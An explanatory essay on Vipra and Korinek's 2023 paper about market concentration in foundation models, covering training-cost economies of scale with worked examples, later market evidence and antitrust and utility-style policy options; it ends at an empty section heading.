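# Compute Costs and Market Concentration in Foundation Models: Vipra and Korinek's 2023 Paper

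## The 2023 paper and its cost argument

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. In September 2023 the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, published Vipra and Korinek's working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while less capable models face strong competition. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Their argument rests mainly on cost. Training a leading model takes so much computing power, data and skilled labour that few firms can pay for it, and the firm with the most customers can spread that cost over the most use.

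Jai Vipra held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also had posts at the Centre and at Brookings. Brookings receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but says this did not influence the findings. Vipra and Korinek later rewrote the paper for the journal *Economic Policy*. The new version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes fierce competition among the leading developers and treats concentration as a future possibility.

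### The market in mid-2023

OpenAI was well ahead when Vipra and Korinek were writing. It had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other frontier model (one of the most capable foundation models at a given time) quite matched it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts OpenAI's share of 2023 spending on generative AI at 39%, Microsoft's at 30% and Google's at 7%. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so about 69% of the $3 billion market depended on OpenAI's technology. Google's PaLM 2 came close to GPT-4 in capability, and Anthropic had just released Claude 2. Behind these were many other models, including many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's LLaMA was the most influential of the open-weight models, and outside researchers had built many variants of it.

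A Google engineer, Luke Sernau, had argued that spring that no such lead could last. Fortune (2023) reported that Sernau's memo circulated inside the company in early April. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. (A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors.) Sernau pointed to what outsiders had done in the few weeks since LLaMA leaked. They had run language models on a phone and adapted them on a laptop in an evening. One team had spent $300 training a variant called Vicuna, which seemed to match Google's own chatbot on a test that Sernau admitted was suspect. Sernau concluded that free models would overtake closed ones, and that Google should release small models of its own and try to own the ecosystem around them.

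Vipra and Korinek wrote partly in answer to Sernau's memo. They cite Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, who found that small models trained to imitate larger ones do well on general questions but lack the breadth and depth of the originals. But they accept Sernau's point that secrecy may protect a firm less than a strong position in the surrounding ecosystem. A further problem with the memo is that nearly every success on Sernau's list started from a model that Meta had already paid to train.

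### Three costs and a formula

That first bill is for pre-training, the most expensive stage, which produces the general model. Most of it goes on staff and compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate from *The Economist* that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, repeats a cloud provider's estimate of just over $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Vipra and Korinek warn that such figures usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that final runs made up a small share of research and development compute spending at three developers, OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

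Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that adapts the model to a particular use. The developer pays for staff time, for outside workers who rate the model's answers, and for some compute. The customer often supplies the data, since a hospital group, for example, already has treatment records. Sernau's $100 and $300 projects were examples of fine-tuning.

Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. Vipra and Korinek consider a single inference cheap but find the total cost harder to judge, because a business may need millions of answers a day for the model to be worth having. In June 2023 OpenAI charged outside developers $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $2 per million output tokens for access to ChatGPT's technology. Vipra and Korinek could not tell whether those prices covered the cost.

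A high fixed cost and a low running cost together produce economies of scale, a fall in average cost as output grows. Let F be the fixed cost of training, q the number of tokens served, in millions, and c the cost of serving a million tokens. Then:

average cost = F/q + c

The table shows the average cost per million tokens when F = $100 million and c = $1. These values of F and c are illustrative and do not come from the paper, but they are of the right order of magnitude for 2023.

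| Size of the market | One firm serves it all | Two firms split it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | $11.00 | $21.00 |
| 100 trillion tokens | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | $1.10 | $1.20 |

In the middle row, a single firm spends $200 million in total. Two firms spend $300 million to supply the same tokens, because each has trained its own model. The market is a natural monopoly because a second firm adds another F to the total cost and saves nothing, however customers are divided between the two. Vipra and Korinek write in a footnote that a single producer would be best on efficiency grounds alone, but that it would then have substantial market power.

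A newcomer is at a greater cost disadvantage than a rival of equal size. With a tenth of the 100-trillion-token market, it pays $11 per million tokens, while the incumbent with the other nine tenths pays about $2.11. The incumbent has also already spent its $100 million, so in a price war it can cut its price almost to $1 and still gain something on each sale. The newcomer can foresee this and may decide to stay out. Economists call a market contestable when new firms can realistically enter it, which restrains the existing firms. In this example, only a firm that can afford to start at a large scale can realistically enter.

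In the bottom row of the table, though, a second supplier costs customers only ten cents per million tokens, and competition could easily lower the price by more than that. Vipra and Korinek allow for this when they say that a very large market may end up with more than one producer despite the pull towards monopoly. The strength of that pull depends largely on whether training costs grow faster than use. If F rose tenfold while the market stayed at 100 trillion tokens, one firm would pay $11 per million tokens and two would pay $21 each.

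A higher running cost also weakens the effect. Korinek and Vipra reported in early 2024 that OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens generated by GPT-4, a price thought to be near the cost of inference. If c is $30, the middle row becomes $31 for one firm and $32 for two, a difference too small to make much of a case for monopoly.

Judging by later figures, the leading firms seem closer to the original middle row. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used roughly as much compute for research and development as for inference in 2025, which is the case where F equals the total running cost. It puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. If two firms had each paid that training bill to serve the same customers between them, their combined spending would have been about 60% higher. The formula fits these figures only loosely, since it treats F as a one-off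 cost and research spending recurs with every new model. But economies of scale were evidently still large, even after inference had become a major expense.

Anthropic's stock market filing also suggests that average cost is falling. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar of infrastructure cost at the end of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in just over $2, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. Higher prices or better use of idle chips could also account for some of the increase.

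### The other barriers

Economies of scope are savings from serving many different uses with one product. The same language model can plan a holiday and look for errors in computer code. Suppose that each use needs $1 million of fine-tuning on top of the $100 million for pre-training (illustrative figures again). One firm covering 20 uses spends $120 million, while 20 specialists that each train a model from scratch spend just over $2 billion. Vipra and Korinek are a little inconsistent about the size of these economies. They mention "some" economies of scope in their executive summary but expect very large ones in their main text. The main text seems closer to the truth, though specialists need not train from scratch because they can rent or download a general model. The owner of that model therefore has a strong position in the market for general models but doesn't control every application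 built on them.

Data is another obstacle for newcomers. In 2023 the most data-hungry language model had trained on 1.87 trillion words, out of perhaps 100 trillion on the public internet. Vipra and Korinek cite a forecast that professionally edited text could run out as early as 2024. As public text runs short, private data becomes more valuable, and the large technology companies hold most of what people produce online, from emails to search histories. This gives model developers a motive for vertical integration, in which one firm controls several stages of production, such as chips, cloud, models and applications. Some private data is unavailable to both the technology companies and the model developers. For example, a shoe manufacturer gets the most from a model fine-tuned on its own historical records, which the developer does not have.

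Developers who are short of data can make their own by having a model generate training text, practise against itself, or act in a simulated environment. These methods all need computing power, so a firm with no archive of emails can buy computing time and produce synthetic data instead. Vipra and Korinek conclude that success with synthetic data makes compute a more important barrier, and they note that the method can reduce accuracy. The change helps newcomers with plenty of money and no user data, but not those short of both.

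The evidence on talent is weaker. Vipra and Korinek cite a survey in which 32% of organisations found it very difficult to hire AI data scientists and another 46% found it somewhat difficult, but it covered companies of every kind and provides little evidence about the few hundred or few thousand people who can build a frontier model. Their reasoning is more convincing than the data. Training such people takes years, so in the short run a newcomer has to hire them away from the leaders, and Vipra and Korinek assume that few would move to a weaker employer without a large pay rise. Good engineers also find ways to save on compute, which raises what a firm will pay for them.

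Trade secrets became a barrier only recently. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017. Anyone could build on it, and OpenAI had commercial success with it before Google did. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety, and Google did the same with PaLM 2. Such secrets may be hard to keep. Sernau pointed out in the memo that Google's researchers were regularly leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them. If talent is scarce and mobile, each expensive hire brings some of the old employer's secrets to the new one, so the talent and secrecy barriers partly offset each other.

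Vipra and Korinek are cautious about first-mover advantage, the benefit of entering a market early. They borrow a framework from the management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, in which the advantage depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. They judged in 2023 that language models improved in occasional jumps while the market grew quickly. Under those conditions, an early lead lasts only if the leader keeps spending on products, marketing and distribution. Their description of progress as occasional jumps has not held up well, since Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted seven updates to OpenAI's main model in under 20 months. They did add in 2023 that if models learned to improve themselves, change would become rapid and sustained, and only firms investing still more heavily would keep a lead.

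### Where the barrier lies

Summaries of the paper often omit two of its qualifications. One concerns network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. These effects explain much of the dominance of social networks and can cause market tipping, in which advantages that grow with size shift a market from many rivals to one or a few dominant firms. Vipra and Korinek found some network effects in foundation models. For example, conversations with users can become training data, and people write more tutorials for the most popular chatbot. But they called these effects "relatively minor" next to the economies of scale, at least for the time being, and expected them to grow with use. This implies that a leading developer in 2023 had a cost advantage, but that a customer who moved to a better model lost little by leaving the developer's other users behind.

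Vipra and Korinek's other qualification is that compute costs were too low to deter entry for long at the capability levels of the day, even at the $1.2 billion Microsoft had reportedly spent on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. They thought the serious barrier was building larger and more capable models. F in the formula therefore has two different values. The cost of matching last year's best model falls as chips and methods improve, while the cost of building next year's best model rises. Korinek and Vipra later reported that 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, which bears out the falling cost of matching earlier models.

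The paper's projections are now dated. It cited estimates that the compute used to train large models doubled about every ten months, that a model ten times the size of GPT-4 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars to train in three months, and that, on existing trends, the compute for a single model would cost more than US GDP by 2036. The last estimate assumes that no one responds to rising costs. Korinek and Vipra later pointed out that no sector can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely.

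Costs have still risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that since 2020, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database of individual models, finds slower growth. The costliest known run by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is closer to a doubling each year. The database may be missing the most expensive runs, because developers rarely disclose what they spend. Spending at one company, Anthropic, has grown faster than either estimate of training costs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a total that covers inference as well as training.

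### Two tiers

Vipra and Korinek therefore predicted a two-tier market, with a few firms at the frontier and strong competition behind it, because the barriers are high only at the frontier. A developer behind the frontier can train a smaller model on older, cheaper chips if it accepts slower training. It can hire from a much larger pool of engineers, since the work depends less on unwritten knowledge that only the leaders' staff have. It can also copy whatever the leaders have published.

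The prediction is less precise than the term "natural monopoly" implies. Vipra and Korinek sometimes refer to a single producer and sometimes to a small number, and they give no date. The boundary between the tiers also moves, so a firm that stops spending drops into the lower tier even though its model is no worse than before. Vipra and Korinek suggest that a few dominant firms may be able to set the price of the leading models while the others compete for the remaining demand. The dominant firms' power over prices would then depend on how many customers need the best model available, which the paper does not try to estimate.

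## Has the frontier become more concentrated since 2023?

The market that Vipra and Korinek described in 2023 had one clear leader. Several companies now compete for the lead, which changes every few months, so the frontier looks less concentrated than it did. A few companies still control the chips, cloud computing and capital behind it. Korinek and Vipra think concentration could return. That depends largely on whether the cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market for it.

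### The revised paper

Korinek and Vipra presented their revision in Brussels in April 2024 and released working papers that October and November, ahead of the 2025 journal article. By the October version, Korinek and Vipra could already count 14 companies that had surpassed the original GPT-4. They relied on the LMSYS leaderboard, where models compete to answer real requests and users pick the better answer. The leaderboard uses the Elo system, which comes from chess. The probability that model A's answer beats model B's is:

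P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is A's score minus B's. In September 2024, OpenAI's best model scored 1316 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in fifth place, scored 1266. For this 50-point gap, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so P is 1/1.75, or 57%. People comparing the two models' answers would therefore have preferred Llama 3.1's 43% of the time.

The leaderboard may understate differences between models, though. The original GPT-4 scored 1186, so OpenAI's newest model had only a 68% chance of beating it after about 18 months of improvements. A better model has little room to stand out on everyday requests, but a company that wants a model for a long programming task may see a much wider gap. However, Korinek and Vipra point out that a test of scientific knowledge and problem solving showed similar bunching at the top.

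Korinek and Vipra's best example of successful entry is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which reached the top three within 17 months. They take this as a sign that the market is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, which is a large qualification. Musk also controlled X, formerly Twitter, whose data xAI could train on. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre now belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. xAI caught up by matching the leaders' spending, which is roughly what one would expect from the 2023 cost argument.

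Korinek and Vipra also cite observers who thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. Such pricing is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. A firm charging that price never recovers what it spent on training.

Later evidence fits this picture less well. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They found that most closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, stayed at their launch price while they were on sale. New versions often launched at about the same price as the old ones. The leading firms therefore seem to compete mostly by offering better models at the same price.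 Anthropic's stock market filing also suggests that the company now charges well above variable cost.

### Why concentration could return

Korinek and Vipra worry mainly about market tipping. They compare foundation models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many firms entered the market, competed fiercely and lost money for years. When the losses became unsustainable, one or a few survivors took over and earned monopoly profits. On this view, fierce competition today is no evidence against concentration later, because firms may be accepting losses in the hope of being the survivor.

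Economies of scale and user inertia also push the foundation model market toward concentration. People who are used to one chatbot tend to stay with it, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second. OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue in 2024 even after its technical lead had shrunk.

Data could add to the advantage. A popular chatbot collects more conversations, its developer trains on them, and the improved chatbot attracts more users. But Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this loop can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall fast enough. Suppose quality rises with the logarithm of the number of conversations. A leader that goes from one million conversations to two million then gains exactly as much as a rival that goes from 100,000 to 200,000, so its lead does not grow even though it has collected ten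 times as much new data. If returns fall faster than that, the rival catches up. Korinek and Vipra add that user data is not the main source of better models.

They give more weight to a feedback loop in research. A developer with better models can use them to write code and run experiments, and so finish its next model sooner. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. If further progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage could keep growing, and a model that improved itself without human help would increase it further.

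So far, leads have become shorter. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led a combined benchmark index for roughly a year, and that the leader changed more often from April 2024. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February. These rankings can miss a company's lead in models it keeps for its own use, where the effects of the research loop would appear first.

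### Costs against market size

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support. They suspect this contributed to several disguised takeovers in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

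The number of developers that can break even at the frontier depends on how fast their margins grow relative to the cost of a frontier model. Suppose that developers together earn an annual gross margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) of $1 billion, and that each must spend $100 million a year on a frontier model. If they share the margin equally, ten can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has grown 3.09-fold a year. After three years at that rate, each developer must spend $100 million × 3.09³, or about $2.95 billion a year. If their combined margin has doubled every year to reach $8 billion, two can break even. If it has quadrupled every year to reach $64 billion, 21 can.

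The table gives the number of firms that can break even after three years. The starting values are invented.

| Yearly growth in the cost of a frontier model | Margins double yearly | Margins triple yearly | Margins quadruple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 33 | 80 |
| 3.09-fold | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3.5-fold | 1 | 6 | 14 |

The bottom row uses Epoch AI's current estimate of growth in training costs. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues had earlier estimated that these costs were growing two- to threefold a year, and expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion to train by 2027. Poleg charts slower growth, which is closer to the top row.

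*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion in August 2026, more than 20 times the estimated size of the whole generative AI market in 2023. The market's revenue has therefore nearly tripled each year even counting only Anthropic, and adding OpenAI and Google would raise the rate. Higher revenue does not guarantee higher margins, but Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its infrastructure costs. The middle and right-hand columns therefore seem more realistic than the left-hand one, and the number of firms the market can support has probably not collapsed.

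The example assumes the total margin stays the same however many firms share it, but ten firms competing on price may have little margin to share. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that in the short run a 10% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 10%, so lower prices may barely increase the market's total revenue.

Firms also partly choose how much to spend on a frontier model, though the example treats that cost as given. Growth in the market may itself raise costs, because a firm that expects a bigger market can spend more on its next model to get ahead, and its rivals then have to match it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's compute spending, including inference, is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If the leaders reinvest most of what they earn, a larger market may not support more of them.

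### More developers and cheaper models

According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers at what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years.

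This economic frontier consists of the models that offer the highest performance at each price, so a small, cheap model can be on it even if it is far less capable than the best models. Vipra and Korinek's argument is about the most capable models. Having eight developers at the economic frontier benefits customers, but it doesn't mean that all eight can build the most capable model. The OECD itself still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

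Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. By December, 75 of these made open-weight models and only 10 made closed ones. The number making closed models had not changed since April. Since most of the leading models are closed, this looks much like the two-tier market that Vipra and Korinek predicted, with easy entry below the frontier and very little entry at it.

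Competition among the established firms was still intense. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the year held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months before the year ended.

Demirer and colleagues also partly answer the question of how many customers need the best model available. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play choose much weaker ones. Most usage on both OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service goes to models well below the frontier. A monopolist at the frontier would therefore have little power over many of these customers, though it might have a great deal over programmers, who account for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent traffic.

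Customers tend to concentrate their use on one model. More than half of the firms in the Azure data used a single model in a given month, and most of those using several put over 90% of their use on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. It could also reflect inertia, but a firm that relies on one model in March and a different one in July is not locked in. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter suggests that many customers do switch.

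OpenRouter's data probably overstate that turnover, because the service is designed to make switching easy. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and firms that buy straight from a model developer. The Azure data include more established firms, but they end in June 2025 and cover a limited choice of models, none from Anthropic.

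The cost of a fixed level of capability has fallen even faster than the OECD's price index, which roughly halved each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a five- to tenfold annual fall. At either rate, a developer cannot charge a high price for long unless it keeps improving its model. But cheaper inference does not in itself weaken the tendency towards monopoly, because the fixed cost of training becomes a larger share of total cost unless use grows enough to compensate. Customers' bills may not fall either, because AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

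### How close open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge if they are good enough to replace the leaders' products. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in that field matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

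A lag of three to seven months gives a developer little time to earn back the cost of a model. Yet customers have paid much more to avoid the lag. In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The open-weight share rose until August and then fell. Benchmarks may not measure qualities that customers care about, such as reliability over a long task.

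Use of open-weight models has clearly grown since, but it is less clear whether their share has. Cloutier and colleagues describe the summer of 2026 as a breakout period, in which open-weight models became capable of much of the coding and agent work that had made Anthropic successful. Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March. Fireworks now processes about as much in two and a half days as OpenRouter did in most of 2025. But these figures are for single companies on different dates, and because open-weight tokens are so cheap, a large share of tokens would still mean a much smaller share of revenue. Cloutier and colleagues refer to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that now faces wider competition.

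### Chips, cloud and capital

The suppliers behind the models are far more concentrated. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 90% in 2023, and the three largest cloud providers' share of their market at 74%. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of 98% for Nvidia in data centres alone. These figures are old for such a fast-moving industry, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the three largest cloud providers, have been developing their own chips. If those chips succeed, some of Nvidia's market power would move to companies that already lead the cloud market. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, told a Brookings panel in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

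Capital spending is likely to keep the frontier concentrated. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Few other companies could raise such sums, and those that did would still need time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to complete.

The same companies supply model developers, invest in them and compete with them, which matters for competition between models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models. Vertical integration can also lower prices, since an integrated firm does not add a separate profit margin at each stage. Some of these relationships have also become less exclusive. Azure now sells Anthropic's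 models, which were already available through Amazon and Google. The OECD remains concerned that integrated firms could favour their own products, or that developers could offer their most capable models only to selected partners.

*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, rejects the natural-monopoly argument entirely. The evidence on models lends this view some support, since no single firm has come close to serving the whole market. The view is harder to apply to chips and cloud computing, where high market shares have persisted for years alongside heavy investment.

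### If the boom ends

All the developers are counting on investors to keep funding them. *After the AI Crash* (2026) describes companies as investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. Revenue has grown quickly since that paper appeared in March, but a developer that depends on outside funding would still be in trouble if it stopped before sales covered the cost of the next model.

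Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust, as happened with the American railways, unless regulators act first. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the railway industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the nation's track. The deals for Inflection, Adept and Character.ai show how the AI industry could consolidate in a similar way, even without formal mergers.

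A bust could also make entry easier, because developers might stop raising their training budgets so fast and bankrupt firms' chips would be sold cheaply. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it after its developer failed, and the Princeton article suggests that such models could support later innovation. But the next frontier model would still need funding, most likely from companies with large profits from advertising, software or cloud computing.

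## Antitrust, utility-style rules and public compute

A company that dominates chips or cloud computing can use its position to gain an advantage in AI models, and a leading model developer can do the same in applications. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to prevent this and keep the market open to new firms. They also wanted the leading developers to face rules like those for electricity or telephone companies. Neither proposal makes a frontier model cheaper to train. Public compute, meaning government-funded access to computing power for chosen groups, could lower that cost for some developers, but Vipra argued for it only in later work.

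### How market power spreads

Microsoft became the only cloud provider for training and running OpenAI's models as part of its investment in the company, and Anthropic chose Google Cloud as its preferred provider. Vipra and Korinek thought these cloud contracts mattered partly because servers were already scarce in 2023. A developer with a guaranteed supply could keep working through a shortage while its rivals waited.

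Nvidia wanted more competition among cloud providers because the largest ones bought its chips and also designed rival ones. *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 report by Vipra and Myers West for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, describes how Nvidia gave CoreWeave, a small cloud company, preferential access to its best chips and invested $100 million in it. In June 2023 Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from CoreWeave in a deal that could be worth billions. Two months later CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips. CoreWeave became a competitor in the cloud market because of support from Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier.

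Companies that design their own chips have a further advantage because they can supply their own model developers at less than the market price. Google, for example, trained its PaLM model on its own processors. According to Vipra and Myers West, some start-ups avoided cloud providers' chips for fear of becoming dependent on them. Some chose Oracle's cloud because Oracle did not compete with them in AI.

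Integration can also run towards the customer, as in office software. In 2023 Microsoft charged $30 per user per month for Copilot, its AI assistant for Office, and Google planned to charge the same for its own. Vipra and Korinek saw a possible emerging duopoly and compared the integration to Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows 95. They accepted that an AI assistant could also be an ordinary improvement to a word processor. The competition concern is whether it puts other producers of office software, who may have no comparable model, at a disadvantage.

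OpenAI also gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before its release, which let them start building products on it before their competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had personally invested in Stripe. Vipra and Korinek show that these companies had privileged access, but not that any competitor lost business because of it. In 2026, the OECD warned that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in fields such as cybersecurity and finance. Developers sometimes also restrict access for safety reasons.

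Integration can also benefit customers, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge in their revision. It can lower transaction costs and remove a double markup. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to an app maker, and neither has a close rival. Serving each customer costs the developer $20, the app maker has no other costs, and 100 − p people buy the app at a price of p dollars. The developer earns most by charging the app maker $60 per customer, and the app maker then earns most by charging customers $80, so 20 people buy. If one firm owned both businesses, it would charge $60 and 40 people would buy. Total profit would rise from $1,200 to $1,600 despite the lower price.

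This benefit depends on the app maker having market power. If many similar apps competed, they would sell at the $60 they paid for the model. Customers would already have the lower price, and the developer would already be earning $1,600. A merger would then be worthwhile only if it saved costs in some other way or kept competitors out. Vipra and Korinek point out that integration can force a newcomer to invest in several stages of production at once to match the incumbent's costs. Regulators therefore have the most reason to be suspicious when a developer buys into an application market that is already competitive.

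### Keeping the market open

Regulators cannot change the cost of training, but they can stop firms from adding to the concentration it causes. Vipra and Korinek do not want regulators to decide how many developers there should be.

Merger review is the most familiar tool. Vipra and Korinek want authorities to ask how a merger would affect the cost of compute and other inputs, and whether it would favour some firms in application markets. They also want stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's technology before a court undoes the deal. Partnerships need similar scrutiny. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and so gained much of what it would have got by buying the company.

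Predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive out competitors and expects to raise prices later, is harder to police. OpenAI launched ChatGPT free of charge, although Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators regularly collect data on developers' costs, but regulators would still have to decide which costs to count. In the earlier example of a firm with a $100 million training bill and 100 trillion tokens to serve, a price of $1.50 per million tokens would be above the running cost of $1 but below the average cost of $2. Regulators would also need evidence beyond cost data to prove that the low price was part of a plan to monopolise the market.

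A more drastic option is to bar cloud providers from investing in model developers. Vipra and Myers West go further and list ways to separate almost every stage:

- cloud computing from chip design
- Nvidia's chips from CUDA, the software that most developers use to program them (or a requirement that CUDA work with other chips)
- model development from cloud computing

One argument for separating cloud companies from model developers is that a cloud company has a strong incentive to favour its own models over those of its customers. But separation could reduce the number of developers. Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI by 2024, and Google and Amazon were major investors in Anthropic. Without this money, the two start-ups might not have reached the frontier as quickly.

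Vipra and Korinek also propose limits on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Such limits would help newcomers hire experienced staff. California already bans these clauses, so the change would make little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there.

Vipra and Korinek's last resort is to break companies up by function, as the US government did with the telephone company AT&T. Investors in frontier developers might have to stay out of cloud computing or search, for example, or a developer might have to give up exclusive control of its training data. Splitting by function fits the cost argument better than splitting a developer into two smaller competitors, which would each have to pay for their own frontier model. But a split by function would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged.

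### Treating leading developers like utilities

If only a few firms can build the best models, competition alone may not keep quality high and prices low. Vipra and Korinek therefore suggest minimum standards for performance, safety and privacy, with audits to check them. Developers would also have to keep their models running reliably, because a business built on one model may be unable to switch quickly. Governments could make these rules a condition of a licence to operate. Vipra and Korinek also suggest that frontier developers could have to spend a proportionate amount on safety research, an idea borrowed from banking, where large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks.

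A non-discrimination rule would require developers to treat similar customers alike. US law already forbids electricity suppliers from giving any customer an undue preference. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to offer Stripe's competitors early access to GPT-4 on the same terms. The rule would also prevent a developer that ran an app store from favouring its own apps. This seems one of the more practical proposals, since a regulator can compare two customers' terms without knowing what the service costs to provide.

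Vipra and Korinek are doubtful about price caps, which require a regulator to know a developer's costs. The regulator may not be able to work out those costs or a fair return. A generous cap encourages wasteful investment, while political pressure for a low one can lead to too little investment or a worse product. Costs also change too quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least fivefold a year, so a cap that matched it would be about five times too high a year later. Vipra and Korinek suggest instead letting the developer propose prices for the regulator to approve, but the regulator would still need to know something about costs.

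Complying with regulation has fixed costs, which large firms can bear more easily. Suppose compliance costs every frontier developer $10 million a year. That adds 10 cents per million tokens for a developer serving 100 trillion tokens a year, and $1 for a newcomer serving 10 trillion. Utility-style rules can therefore raise the barriers to entry that antitrust is supposed to lower. Vipra and Korinek noted that the heads of Google and OpenAI were both asking for more regulation in 2023, and warned that it could entrench their companies. They expect antitrust authorities to offset this effect but give little detail on how.

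Vipra and Korinek also want AI products to follow the same rules as the people and products they replace. An AI system that screens job applicants, for instance, should have to follow the same anti-discrimination rules as a human recruiter. They think this could encourage models designed for a single sector and so increase competition.

### What changed in the revision

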